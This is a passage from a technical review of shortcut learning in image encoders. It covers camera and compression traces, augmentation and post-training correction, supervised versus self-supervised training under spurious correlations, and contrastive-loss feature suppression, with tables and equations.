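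These experiments establish a cause, but they do not show that compression does much harm in practice. ImageNet's natural association is weaker than $p = 10\%$, and weak correlations did not noticeably reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs. Even in a test designed to exaggerate the effect, an ordinary ResNet-50's distraction for JPEG settings was only 2.7 points.

### Camera data and captions

Captions can play the same role as class labels. About 40 million images in Re-LAION-2B, a revised version of the LAION web dataset, still have camera data. Stojnić and colleagues sorted these images' captions into 6,238 topics and found clear associations between topic and camera data. For example, football photographs tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

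They then built three training sets of 6.4 million images each. One was a random sample, in which the correlation between topic and camera data had a V of 0.255. To strengthen the correlation, they kept only images from the 40 most common topics within each combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity, which raised V to 0.396. To weaken it, they evened out the topics within each combination, which lowered V to 0.166.

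Encoders trained with CLIP's method on the more strongly correlated set had consistently higher distraction and the lowest semantic accuracy. Those trained on the weakly correlated set had the highest semantic accuracy and tended to have the lowest distraction. Results for metadata prediction were less consistent. Selecting images by topic could also have affected semantic accuracy by changing what the encoders trained on, although the proportions of topics were broadly similar in the three sets.

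### Blur, colour changes and greyscale

A self-supervised encoder can match two crops of one photograph by their shared camera and compression traces, just as it can by their shared background. Augmentation makes this harder by altering each crop at random, so that the traces in one no longer match those in the other.

Blur, colour jitter and greyscale conversion remove different parts of the signal. Blur averages neighbouring pixels, which weakens the fine patterns left by compression, sharpening and resizing. Colour jitter randomly changes brightness, contrast and colour, so an encoder can rely less on how a particular camera renders them. Greyscale conversion removes colour, including any sign that the file stored colour at reduced resolution. In supervised training, the same changes make the traces less predictive of the class.

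Stojnić and colleagues tested these augmentations on ResNet-50, using the original ImageNet labels. Blur alone reduced sensitivity to processing but had little effect on sensitivity to the camera. All three together reduced both. The table compares augmentation with a correction applied after training. The first three rows give the accuracy of a linear head, and the last three give distraction in percentage points.

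| Measure | Chance | Ordinary training | With augmentation | Corrected afterwards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG setting | 16.7% | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Resizing | 33.3% | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 46.9% |
| Camera manufacturer | 11.1% | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Semantic accuracy | – | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| Distraction, JPEG | – | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Distraction, resizing | – | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
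| Distraction, camera type | – | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

Augmentation roughly halved the distraction while lowering semantic accuracy by about one point, although on other data the same changes can remove information that the task needs. Much of the information about the settings stayed in the representation, and augmentation mainly reduced its influence on which images count as similar.

DINOv2, one of the least sensitive encoders in the 2025 study, trains with all three of these augmentations. The study also gives evidence that the augmentations have an effect separate from that of training without labels. Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-style encoder on the same captioned images with and without DINOv2's colour changes and blur. The augmentations greatly reduced both what a linear head could learn about processing and the effect of processing on recognition. Their effect on camera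 information was smaller and less consistent.

Augmentation is probably not the whole explanation. SigLIP, another caption-trained encoder, encodes less information about JPEG compression than similar models do, although it trains without heavy augmentation. A large supervised vision transformer was also slightly less sensitive to camera type than two self-supervised encoders. Among the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph, 53.1% came from the same type of camera with the supervised model, compared with 54.1% with DINOv2 and 58.3% with MoCo v3. The figure for CLIP was 70.0%.

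Overall, the self-supervised encoders in the study showed less of this kind of bias than the supervised and especially the caption-trained ones, but the groups also differed in their architectures and training images. Saleknia and Sabokrou's linear head could separate original from enlarged images using DINOv2's features, so some of this bias remains in that encoder.

### Correcting an encoder after training

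Most users cannot retrain a large encoder with new augmentations. For them, Stojnić and colleagues add a linear layer $f$ that transforms the representation $z$ of each image, while the encoder itself stays frozen. They train it against a linear classifier $h$ that tries to name the image's JPEG setting. The procedure alternates between two steps, ten times in all:

1. Train $h$ to predict the JPEG setting from $f(z)$, keeping $f$ fixed.
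2. Train $f$ to make that prediction fail, keeping $h$ fixed.

The JPEG labels cost nothing, because the researchers compress the images themselves. In the second step, $f$ minimises the sum of three terms, with weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$:

$$-\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{f(z_i)\cdot z_i}{\tau}\right) \;-\; \frac{\beta}{N^2}\sum_{\substack{i \neq j \\ m_i = m_j}} \log\!\left(1-\sigma\!\left(\frac{f(z_i)\cdot f(z_j)}{\tau}\right)\right) \;+\; \frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(u \,\|\, h(f(z_i))\big)$$

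Here $N$ is the number of images, $m_i$ is the JPEG setting of image $i$, $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ is a temperature. The $\alpha$ term keeps the new representation close to the old one. The $\beta$ term pushes apart images with the same setting. The $\gamma$ term moves the classifier's output toward $u$, which gives every setting equal probability.

The correction reduced sensitivity in supervised, self-supervised and caption-trained encoders. It also reduced sensitivity to resizing and camera type, although the extra layer was trained only against JPEG settings. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that reducing reliance on one shortcut, such as the background, can increase reliance on another. The results probably differ because compression, resizing and the camera all affect the same fine pixel patterns, whereas a background and an object beside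 a car are separate cues.

Some information about the JPEG setting survived even with augmentation and correction combined. A new linear head identified the setting 24.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. A more flexible classifier might recover more, since the correction trains only against a linear one.

The correction often improved accuracy on drawings, sketches and damaged photographs, with the largest gains for the most sensitive encoders, but it sometimes reduced accuracy for less sensitive ones such as DINOv2. Augmentation during training raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 34.5% to 37.7%, and on a set of sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. Some of this gain may come from something other than ignoring camera and compression traces, because training on greyscale images also prepares an encoder to recognise black-and-white sketches.

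Replacing photographs with generated images does not necessarily remove the traces. Stojnić and colleagues trained an encoder on images generated by Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same JPEG settings. The encoder was still about as sensitive to processing as one trained on ImageNet photographs, which suggests that Stable Diffusion had reproduced traces from its own training data. Similarly, when Zeng and colleagues trained a separate generator on each of the three web collections, a classifier correctly identified the source collection for 77.6% of the generated images.

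Sensitivity to these traces can also be useful. In a test on images from many generators, the encoders trained with strong correlations between class and JPEG setting distinguished generated images from real ones better than the encoder trained on ordinary ImageNet. An encoder for detecting generated images may therefore need the information that the correction is meant to remove.

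## Supervised and self-supervised learning compared when label and shortcut always agree

Many of the self-supervised encoders described so far differed from the supervised ones in size, architecture or training images, as well as in their use of labels. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) made a closer comparison in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* by training both kinds of encoder on the same biased images. Their results are strong evidence that training without labels can reduce a bias, at least in the extreme case where the shortcut agrees with the label in every training image.

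### Why an encoder might keep more without labels

Supervised training optimizes a network only to predict the label, so when an easy digit is enough to do this, there is little pressure on the network to learn features of the photograph beside it. Shi and colleagues call this objective target-driven. They call self-supervised objectives input-driven, because they train a representation to describe the image, whether or not the description helps predict a label.

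SimCLR, a contrastive method, shows how this could work. Its encoder must match two views of the same image within a batch. If half the images in a batch of 128 show a zero, recognising the zero still leaves about 64 candidates, so the encoder needs more detail, some of which can come from the photograph. An autoencoder has an even broader task, since it must rebuild the whole image from a compressed representation.

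The argument may not hold, because SimCLR could also tell the images apart by the handwriting. It also applies less directly to SimSiam and BYOL, two self-supervised methods that match views of one image without pushing different images apart.

### The digit-and-photograph test

Shi and colleagues adapted Shah and colleagues' stacked images, which join a handwritten digit to a small photograph. In training, a zero always came with a car and a one with an aeroplane. In the test, the pairing was random, so the digit gave no information about the photograph. The researchers compared SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL with four kinds of autoencoder and a supervised network:

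1. Train an encoder on the matched images, then freeze it.
2. Fit one linear head on matched images and another on randomly paired images.
3. Use each head to classify the photographs in new, randomly paired images.

The table gives average accuracy on the photographs, where chance is 50%. The last column comes from subtracting the paper's figures for linear head bias, defined below.

| Encoder training | Head fitted on random pairs | Head fitted on matched pairs |
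|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised (three methods) | 86.1% | 51.3% |
| Autoencoders (four methods) | 79.9% | 50.6% |
| Supervised | 51.5% | 50.7% |

With a linear head fitted on random pairs, every self-supervised method scored at least 84.8% and every autoencoder at least 78.0%. Their encoders had kept the information needed to tell cars from aeroplanes, while the supervised encoder had kept almost none that a linear head could use.

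With a head fitted on matched pairs, the self-supervised score is 51.3% (86.1 minus 34.8), which is close to chance. The representation contained the information, but the head relied on the digit. Self-supervised training therefore reduced the bias only when the head was fitted on unbiased data, and otherwise inherited it. Training an encoder without labels on a biased collection, then fitting a head on the same collection with labels, would have gained almost nothing in this test.

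The researchers tuned each method separately, which gave the supervised network 16 filters in its first layer and SimSiam 128. This difference cannot explain the supervised network's failure, because the plain autoencoder also had 16 filters and scored 81.1%. The researchers also augmented the digit and the photograph separately before joining them, so every view kept part of each. The result may not hold for ordinary crops of a whole image, some of which would contain only the shortcut.

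### Linear head bias and shift sensitivity

Shi and colleagues split the loss of accuracy in a new setting into a part due to the head and a remainder. Let $f$ be the encoder, $c_i$ a head fitted on data like the training set, and $c_o$ a head fitted on data from the new setting. $\mathrm{acc}_i$ and $\mathrm{acc}_o$ are accuracy in the two settings. Linear head bias is the accuracy gained in the new setting by replacing the head:

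$$b = \mathrm{acc}_o(f, c_o) - \mathrm{acc}_o(f, c_i)$$

Shift sensitivity is the loss that remains when each setting has its own head:

$$s = \mathrm{acc}_i(f, c_i) - \mathrm{acc}_o(f, c_o)$$

The two add up to the whole loss for a model with an ordinary head:

$$b + s = \mathrm{acc}_i(f, c_i) - \mathrm{acc}_o(f, c_i)$$

| Encoder training | Linear head bias | Shift sensitivity | Whole loss |
|---|---|---|---|
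| Self-supervised | 34.8 | 13.7 | 48.5 |
| Autoencoders | 29.3 | 20.0 | 49.3 |
| Supervised | 0.8 | 47.6 | 48.4 |

The total loss is nearly the same for all three, so an ordinary test would have shown no difference between them. The supervised head bias is low because a new head had almost nothing to recover, so a low figure is not a good sign in itself.

Shift sensitivity measures more than what the encoder has lost. On matched images, a head can get nearly every answer right from the digit, but on randomly paired images it has to classify the photograph. Some of the 13.7 points may arise because photographs are harder to classify than digits.

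### A harder pair of photographs

Farndale, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging*, ran a similar test with cars and trucks, which look more alike than cars and aeroplanes. Their standard self-supervised encoder reached 64% accuracy when the digits were random, compared with 72.6% for a model trained on the photographs alone. Chance is 50%, so the encoder kept about three fifths of the above-chance accuracy available without the digit. This supports the claim that self-supervised encoders can keep a harder feature alongside an easy one, but also shows that the easy feature can displace part of the harder one. The experiment did not include a supervised encoder trained on the same pairs.

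Farndale and colleagues' own method, SpliCER, reserves a section of the network's output for each part of the image and trains that section to match an encoding of that part alone. With the photograph as the chosen part, accuracy rose to 68.4%. The user must know in advance which part the network might neglect and be able to separate it from the rest. Farndale and colleagues warn that a head fitted on top of the encoder can still rely on shortcuts, however the encoder was trained.

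### When the correlation is less than perfect

Shi and colleagues also used coloured shapes, with shape as the core feature and colour as the shortcut. There were three shapes, so chance was 33.3%. When each shape always had its own colour in the encoder's training images, a head fitted on randomly coloured shapes scored 82.7% with self-supervised encoders, 52.5% with autoencoders and 44.0% with the supervised encoder. Heads fitted on the biased images scored about 33% with all three types of encoder. Among the self-supervised methods, scores ranged from 69.2% for SimSiam to 91.1% for BYOL.

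Self-supervised training lost its advantage over supervised training once the correlation was imperfect. At correlation strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, heads fitted on unbiased data recognised shape perfectly with both kinds of encoder. This agrees with the last-layer retraining results of Kirichenko and colleagues, whose supervised encoders learned the harder picture well even when only 1% of the training images conflicted with the digit. When a few training examples conflict with the shortcut, a supervised network can reduce its loss by learning the core feature.

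Real core features are often less clear than a drawn shape. Ye and Zou (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, argue that supervised training learns core features well only when they are less noisy than the spurious ones, where noise is the part of the label that no model can predict from the feature. For example, if experts often disagree about a tumour but the scanner always leaves a clear mark, supervised training may neglect the tumour even when the tumour and the mark do not always agree. Self-supervised training could still have an advantage in such cases, but the coloured shapes cannot test this because their outlines determine the label exactly.

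### Tissue slides and satellite images

To test more realistic images, Shi and colleagues altered two existing datasets. Camelyon17 contains the cancer-detection slides that Delzer and Bender also used. FMoW contains satellite images from five regions of the world, and the task is to name the type of building or land use. At correlation strength 1, all the healthy tissue in Camelyon17 came from two hospitals and all the cancerous tissue from a third. In FMoW, each region supplied its own set of classes, such as toll booths from Asia and barns from Europe. At strength 0.5, the researchers mixed in images that broke these pairings and kept the total number of images the same.

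The table gives average accuracy for Camelyon17 and worst-group accuracy for FMoW, in per cent. "New" heads were fitted on a tenth of the original test images, and "old" heads on the training images. The old-head scores are again calculated by subtraction.

| Dataset and strength | Self-supervised, new | Autoencoders, new | Supervised, new | Self-supervised, old | Autoencoders, old | Supervised, old |
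|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, unaltered | 89.8 | 86.9 | 86.8 | 81.0 | 55.2 | 79.4 |
| Camelyon17, 0.5 | 85.7 | 86.3 | 81.5 | 77.8 | 65.6 | 78.1 |
| Camelyon17, 1 | 80.9 | 83.1 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 65.1 | 67.5 |
| FMoW, unaltered | 29.6 | 22.8 | 35.6 | 22.3 | 15.5 | 28.7 |
| FMoW, 0.5 | 30.0 | 20.5 | 32.3 | 23.3 | 17.5 | 26.3 |
| FMoW, 1 | 26.9 | 18.3 | 25.7 | 19.7 | 14.9 | 20.4 |

For strength 0, Shi and colleagues give only a graph. The unaltered datasets are not a substitute, because the altered versions have fewer images.

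With new heads, self-supervised training led supervised training on Camelyon17 by 4.2 points at strength 0.5 and 7.5 at strength 1. On FMoW, it trailed by 2.3 points at strength 0.5 and led by 1.2 at strength 1. The paper's text gives the leads at strength 1 as 10% and 2%, which is more than its tables support. Still, on both datasets, supervised accuracy fell roughly twice as much as self-supervised accuracy from strength 0.5 to strength 1.

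Results also depended on the self-supervised method. At strength 1 on Camelyon17, SimCLR scored 85.8% and BYOL scored 74.8%, compared with 73.4% for the supervised network. Supervised results varied by about six points between runs, which is more than BYOL's lead.

On Camelyon17 at strength 1, self-supervised encoders clearly outperformed supervised ones even with an old head (76.8% against 67.5%), unlike in the digit test. They had no lead at strength 0.5, and on FMoW supervised training was slightly ahead with old heads at every strength in the table. Self-supervised encoders can therefore keep an advantage with a biased head, but these experiments do not show that they generally do.

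The head bias in these tests has more than one cause. The Camelyon17 test images come from a hospital that is absent from the training set, so a new head adapts to unfamiliar staining and scanning as well as to the missing correlation. Autoencoders had a head bias of 31.7 points even on the unaltered slides, which have no added correlation.

Shift sensitivity can be misleading here too. On unaltered FMoW it was 37.7 points for supervised training and 9.1 for self-supervised training, and Shi and colleagues treat the lower figure as a major advantage of self-supervised training. But adding these figures to the accuracies in the table gives accuracies of 73.3% and 38.7% in the original setting. The supervised model's accuracy fell further because it started much higher, and it was more accurate than the self-supervised model in both settings.

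### When labels help an encoder ignore a feature

Labels can also protect an encoder against image corruption. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) compared SimCLR with supervised training, using the same augmentations for both, on small photographs corrupted by effects such as fog and frost. As the corruption grew stronger, SimCLR's accuracy could fall from about 80% to 40%, while supervised accuracy stayed relatively stable.

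The corruption in that test did not indicate the class, so it was not a shortcut, and supervised training gave the network a reason to ignore it. A method that rewards describing the image may encode fog as readily as the object behind it. Similarly, in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020), increasing the number of distinct digits added to ImageNet photographs made contrastive encoders much worse at recognising the objects but had little effect on a network trained on object labels.

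Whether labels help depends on how the easy feature relates to them. If the feature predicts the label perfectly, supervised training may learn nothing else. If the two are unrelated, supervised training can discard the feature, while a self-supervised encoder may encode it at the expense of the object.

### Larger and newer encoders

Shi and colleagues used a four-layer network for the digit test and DenseNet-121, a standard convolutional network, for the tissue and satellite images. Recent pathology encoders are much larger and learn from large collections of tissue images. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten of them and found that all strongly represented the hospital an image came from. Only one represented biological features more strongly than the hospital, and the difference was slight.

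Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested whether information about the hospital affects diagnosis. They froze six pathology encoders and trained a classifier on their outputs to combine the patches of each slide. Across four cancer datasets, they raised the association between hospital and diagnosis in the training slides from none to the maximum, measured by Cramér's V, and kept the test slides free of it. Accuracy generally fell as the association grew.

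The encoders had finished training before the researchers introduced the correlation, so only the classifier on top could have learned it. This extends the finding about biased heads to large modern encoders, although these classifiers were more flexible than a linear head. The study does not test whether self-supervised encoders keep more than supervised ones, because it had no supervised encoder.

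The choice of encoder still made a large difference. Carretero and colleagues averaged accuracy over the whole range of correlations. With the simpler of two classifiers, the averages ranged from 67.3% for KAIKO, trained on images alone, to 85.0% for CONCH, trained on images and text. They also tried ComBat, a statistical correction that removes each hospital's typical offset and spread from the representation. It lowered the average in 34 of 48 comparisons, possibly because hospital and diagnosis are hard to separate when they nearly coincide.

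Encoders for everyday photographs also rely on context. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares objects in typical combinations, such as a toaster with a microwave, with the same kinds of object in unusual ones, such as a toaster with a car. Models from five families, including self-supervised encoders, scored 5 to 11 points lower on the unusual combinations. The gap was smaller for larger models but did not disappear, and more pretraining data did not reduce it. Here too, the score depends on both the encoder and the head, and the families differ in more than their use of labels.

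None of these newer studies trains large supervised and self-supervised encoders on the same fully biased images, so the advantage Shi and colleagues found for self-supervised encoders remains untested at that scale.

### Why the head needs conflicting examples

If every zero is paired with a photograph of a car, it is impossible to tell from the labelled images whether the label refers to the digit or the photograph. A better encoder can preserve both features, but this doesn't determine which one the user wants. Labelled images that pair digits and photographs at random resolve the ambiguity, because only one of the two features still predicts the label.

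Whitening, which removes a head's preference for features with high variance, helps only while some examples conflict. Holstege and colleagues derive the weights of a whitened head for artificial data in which a core and a spurious cue are equally noisy. After adjusting for the scale of the spurious cue, the ratio of the core weight to the spurious weight approaches

$$\frac{1+\sigma^2-\rho^2}{\rho\,\sigma^2}$$

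$\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\rho$ is the correlation between the spurious cue and the label. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the core cue gets about 46 times the weight of the spurious cue when the two agree in 90% of the training examples, and about 5 times when they agree in 99%. The theorem does not cover perfect agreement, but the ratio of the weights approaches one as $\rho$ approaches one. If the weights are equal, the cues cancel out on examples where they conflict, and the head performs at chance.

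## Shortcuts that self-supervised training tasks create

In the digit-and-photograph tests, the shortcut was a cue that predicted the label. A self-supervised task can also have its own shortcuts, cues that let the encoder solve the task without learning much about what an image shows. These cues need not be linked to any class.

### Colour fringes and the position of a patch

Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, trained a network to predict which of eight neighbouring positions one square patch of a photograph occupied relative to another. The idea was that a network that recognises a cat's ear and nose can tell which goes above the other.

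Lines and textures that run from one patch into the next would show the patches' relative position, so the researchers left a gap of half a patch between them and shifted each patch by up to seven pixels. The network still learned a shortcut, which relied on chromatic aberration. Some of the patches it treated as similar showed unrelated things but came from the same part of the frame. Camera lenses focus each colour differently, and in some cameras the green layer of the picture comes out slightly smaller than the red and blue layers. This leaves green and magenta fringes that vary across the frame, so the network can infer where each patch was and work out their relative position.

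To confirm this, Doersch and colleagues trained a network to predict a patch's absolute position. On the 10% of images it handled best, its typical error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. They then removed the green–magenta component of every pixel, which turns a slightly green pixel with red, green and blue values of 100, 130 and 100 into a grey one with 110 for all three. The error rose to 0.321. Selecting the best images makes both errors look better compared with guessing, so the rise from 0.255 to 0.321 is the better evidence that the network used the fringes. Replacing two of the three colour channels with noise was about as effective a remedy as removing the green–magenta component.

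### Training a second network to remove easy cues

Fixes like this depend on somebody noticing the cue. Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, automated the search with a second network that edits each image before the encoder receives it. The encoder learns to solve the task on the edited images, while the editing network $E$ learns to make the task harder by minimising

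$$-\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i \lVert x_i - E(x_i) \rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the encoder's loss and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for changing the image. The editor can worsen the encoder's performance the most with the least change to the image by removing small cues that the encoder relies on heavily.

The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 by training an encoder to predict how far an image had been rotated. They added a cue to each image before rotating it, then measured how accurately a linear head on the frozen encoder classified the object.

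| Planted cue | Without the editor | With the editor |
|---|---|---|
| Small arrow in a corner | 17.8% | 76.8% |
| Artificial colour fringes | 19.3% | 73.5% |

Accuracy was 81.8% with no planted cue, so the editor restored most of the lost accuracy. The gains were smaller on ImageNet without planted cues, at 1.8 to 3.7 points across four tasks. In the rotation task, the editor hid text and watermarks, which show a picture's orientation. In a task that matches altered copies of an image, it changed the overall colour.

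The editor also altered the eyes and noses of dogs, which help a network predict rotation but are also useful for recognising dogs. Minderer and colleagues therefore define a shortcut by the training task alone and give the final classifier two representations, one of the edited image and one of the original. The method did not improve the ImageNet accuracy of SimCLR, whose augmentations already include some of the changes the editor learned to make.

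### How the contrastive loss can discard features

In SimCLR and similar contrastive methods, let $z$ be the representation of one view, scaled to length one, $z^+$ that of the matching view, and $z^-_k$ those of $m$ other images, the negatives. The contrastive loss is

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{z \cdot z^+/\tau}}{e^{z \cdot z^+/\tau} + \sum_{k=1}^{m} e^{z \cdot z^-_k/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. Suppose there are 255 negatives, $\tau$ is 0.1, and two representations have a similarity of 1 if they share a cue and 0 if they do not. If the cue is unique to each image, like a serial number, the loss is about 0.01, and the encoder has almost nothing left to learn. If the cue is one of ten colours, about 25 negatives share it and the loss is still about 3.3. The encoder can lower it only by learning something else.

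Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Flow Encoders*, tested a cue of the first kind by adding a different random patch to the top left corner of every image. The patch covered a ninth of the image and was unrelated to its class. On STL-10, which has ten classes of photographs, the accuracy of a linear head on SimCLR's encoder fell from 70.2% without the patches to 10.0% with them, which is chance. A masked autoencoder scored 55.5% without the patches and 56.1% with them. The comparison between the two methods is not exact, because the SimCLR encoder had only three convolutional layers and the autoencoder was a vision transformer, but SimCLR's drop is measured against its own score without the patches. The study's own method, which trains a representation to hold all the information that one view contains about the other, also did not lose accuracy (49.8% without the patches, 52.2% with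 them).

The loss can permit this failure even without an artificial serial number. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved that an encoder which discards a feature can reach the same minimum loss as one which keeps it. With very many negatives, the loss splits into two parts, apart from a constant:

$$\frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z - z^+ \rVert^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}\,\log \mathbb{E}\, e^{z^+ \cdot z^-/\tau}$$

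The left-hand term is smallest when both views have the same representation. The right-hand term is smallest when the representations of different images spread evenly over a sphere. If colour and shape each vary evenly over such a sphere, an encoder that outputs only the colour satisfies both conditions, and so does one that outputs only the shape. Adding the other feature lowers neither term. This holds even if colour and shape are uncorrelated, unlike the digit and the photograph in Shi and colleagues' test.

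Real features are rarely spread so evenly, and the theorem does not predict which features training will discard. Robinson and colleagues therefore trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings on images that varied in colour, shape and texture, with ten values of each. Encoders with a lower loss tended to represent colour better but shape and texture worse. Similarly, seven encoders trained on photographs overlaid with digits tended to recognise the digits better and the objects worse as the loss fell. A lower contrastive loss therefore does not always mean a more useful encoder.

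Making the task harder improved the encoding of shape and texture but worsened that of colour. Lowering the temperature, which gives more weight to the negatives most similar to the image, had this effect, and so did choosing harder negatives. Robinson and colleagues explain this with a second theorem, which shows that if an image and its negatives all share a feature, the best encoder discards that feature because it doesn't distinguish them. If an encoder relies on colour, images of the same colour are the hardest for it to separate. Concentrating on those images therefore leads it to learn shape but makes colour less useful.

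### Implicit feature modification

To avoid this trade-off, Robinson and colleagues modify the representations instead of the images. Their method, implicit feature modification (IFM), moves each representation by up to a distance $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss most. For a negative, that direction is always towards $z$, and for the matching view it is always away from $z$. The modified loss therefore has a simple form:

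$$\ell_\varepsilon = -\log \frac{e^{(z \cdot z^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(z \cdot z^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau} + \sum_{k} e^{(z \cdot z^-_k + \varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

The encoder trains on the average of $\ell$ and $\ell_\varepsilon$, which rewards keeping the features it already uses as well as finding new ones. In the serial-number example, setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 makes $\ell_\varepsilon$ about 0.08, which is seven times the ordinary loss but still small. IFM may therefore do little against a cue that identifies every image perfectly.

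In the colour, shape and texture test, IFM improved all three features at each of three temperatures. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, all three values of $\varepsilon$ raised accuracy, at best from 80.4% to 81.1%. On lung scans, the representation explained 61.5% of the variation in a measure of lung function, up from 56.6%, but accuracy at grading patients' breathlessness barely changed (50.4% to 50.6% at best). These tests measure how much an encoder represents overall, not its accuracy on conflicting examples.

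Later remedies change either the negatives or the loss. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) describes a 2024 method that draws an image's negatives from its own cluster, so the model cannot use features shared by the whole cluster to tell the image from its negatives. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) attributes the problem to the loss term that spreads representations evenly, and proposes easing it with unbalanced optimal transport, a looser way of matching two distributions.

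The most recent, from October 2026, is by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*. They treat every image as a class of its own with two members, its two views, and minimise

$$-\log \operatorname{tr}\!\left((\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Sigma_B\right)$$

Here $\Sigma_B$ measures how much the representation varies between images, and $\Sigma_W$ measures how much it varies between two views of the same image. The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable. The trace sums the ratio of between-image variation to within-image variation over all directions. When $\lambda$ is negligible, a feature that varies little between images can count as much as one that varies a lot, provided augmentation changes it proportionally less.

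Wu and colleagues tested this on artificial points with 18 coordinates. Two coordinates determined the class. The other 16 were random but changed little between views, so these 16 could identify a point much as the corner patches identified a photograph. In single runs, accuracy was 58.0% with SimCLR's representation and 85.3% with theirs, compared with 50% by chance. They also pretrained encoders on images of white blood cells and fine-tuned them to diagnose a type of leukaemia. Their encoder classified 18 of 24 new patients correctly and SimCLR's classified 16, too small a difference to establish an advantage.

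### How augmentation links groups

Contrastive training can also favour the background because augmentation can make images of different birds on the same background look alike. A tight crop of a waterbird on water may show some water and an indistinct wing, and a photograph of a landbird over water could yield almost the same crop. The first crop is much less likely to resemble a crop of a waterbird in a forest. *Views Can Be Deceiving* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the link between two groups as the probability that augmentation turns an image from one into something that could belong to the other. It calls this link "spurious connectivity" when the groups share only the spurious feature, here the background. The paper's example swaps the symbols that its definitions give to two of these links, so this paragraph names links by what the groups share.

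Suppose the four Waterbirds groups are equally common, and augmentation links an image to them with these weights:

| Linked group | Weight | For a waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|
| Its own group | 0.60 | Waterbirds on water |
| The group sharing only its background | 0.25 | Landbirds on water |
| The group sharing only its class | 0.10 | Waterbirds on land |
| The opposite group | 0.05 | Landbirds on land |

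The analysis uses a version of the contrastive loss whose solution is easy to calculate. Put the weights for all four groups in a matrix $A$, and let each row of $F$ be the representation of one group. Training minimises

$$\lVert A - FF^\top \rVert^2$$

and the solution consists of the directions in which $A$ has its largest eigenvalues. To find the eigenvalue for the background, add the weights of the groups that share it and subtract the others. The same rule gives the eigenvalue for class:

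$$\text{background: } 0.60 + 0.25 - 0.10 - 0.05 = 0.70$$

$$\text{class: } 0.60 + 0.10 - 0.25 - 0.05 = 0.40$$

The representation gives each feature a coordinate proportional to the square root of its eigenvalue. Ignoring a common scale factor, a waterbird on water lies at $(\sqrt{0.70}, \sqrt{0.40})$ and a landbird on land at $(-\sqrt{0.70}, -\sqrt{0.40})$.

Now fit a head on data in which the background always matches the bird, so that only these two groups appear. A maximum-margin head places its boundary as far as possible from the training points, which makes its weights proportional to $(\sqrt{0.70}, \sqrt{0.40})$. A waterbird on land lies at $(-\sqrt{0.70}, \sqrt{0.40})$, so its score is

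$$0.40 - 0.70 = -0.30$$

The negative score means "landbird", so the head is wrong. The score is twice the difference between the class link and the background link, so swapping the two middle weights would make the head right. The encoder favors the background entirely because of augmentation, since bird and background are uncorrelated in this example's pretraining images.

A head fitted on all four groups would use only the class coordinate and classify every group correctly, so the example explains failures with a biased head better than failures with a balanced one. A balanced head would still fail if the representation lacked the capacity to encode the weaker direction.

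### Measured links and the failure of rebalancing

Hamidieh and colleagues estimated the strength of the links in real datasets by training a linear classifier on CLIP's representations to tell two groups apart, then measuring its error rate on augmented images.

| Dataset | Share only the spurious feature | Share only the class | Share neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 31.6% | 8.3% | 6.8% |
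| Waterbirds | 25.3% | 11.2% | 7.8% |
| MetaShift | 16.3% | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| CelebA | 10.4% | 3.7% | 2.8% |

Groups that share the spurious feature were the most strongly linked on all four datasets, as in the worked example. However, part of the difference may come from how hard the classes are to tell apart rather than from cropping, because even before augmentation the classifier probably has more difficulty separating waterbirds from landbirds than water from forest.

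If augmentation causes the problem, equalising group sizes during pretraining should not reliably solve it. Hamidieh and colleagues tested this with SimSiam encoders trained from random weights, and fitted every linear head on balanced data. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The last two columns show their remedy, LateTVG, and an encoder trained with labels.

| Dataset | Ordinary SimSiam | Groups equalised by discarding | Groups equalised by repeating | LateTVG | Supervised |
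|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.5 | 77.8 | 81.6 | 81.8 | 81.7 |
| Coloured digits | 80.7 | 70.1 | 75.4 | 77.2 | 94.9 |
| MetaShift | 42.3 | 46.2 | 45.1 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
| CIFAR-10 with coloured lines | 43.4 | 29.0 | 24.1 | 54.6 | 79.6 |
| Waterbirds | 48.3 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 51.9 | 41.1 |

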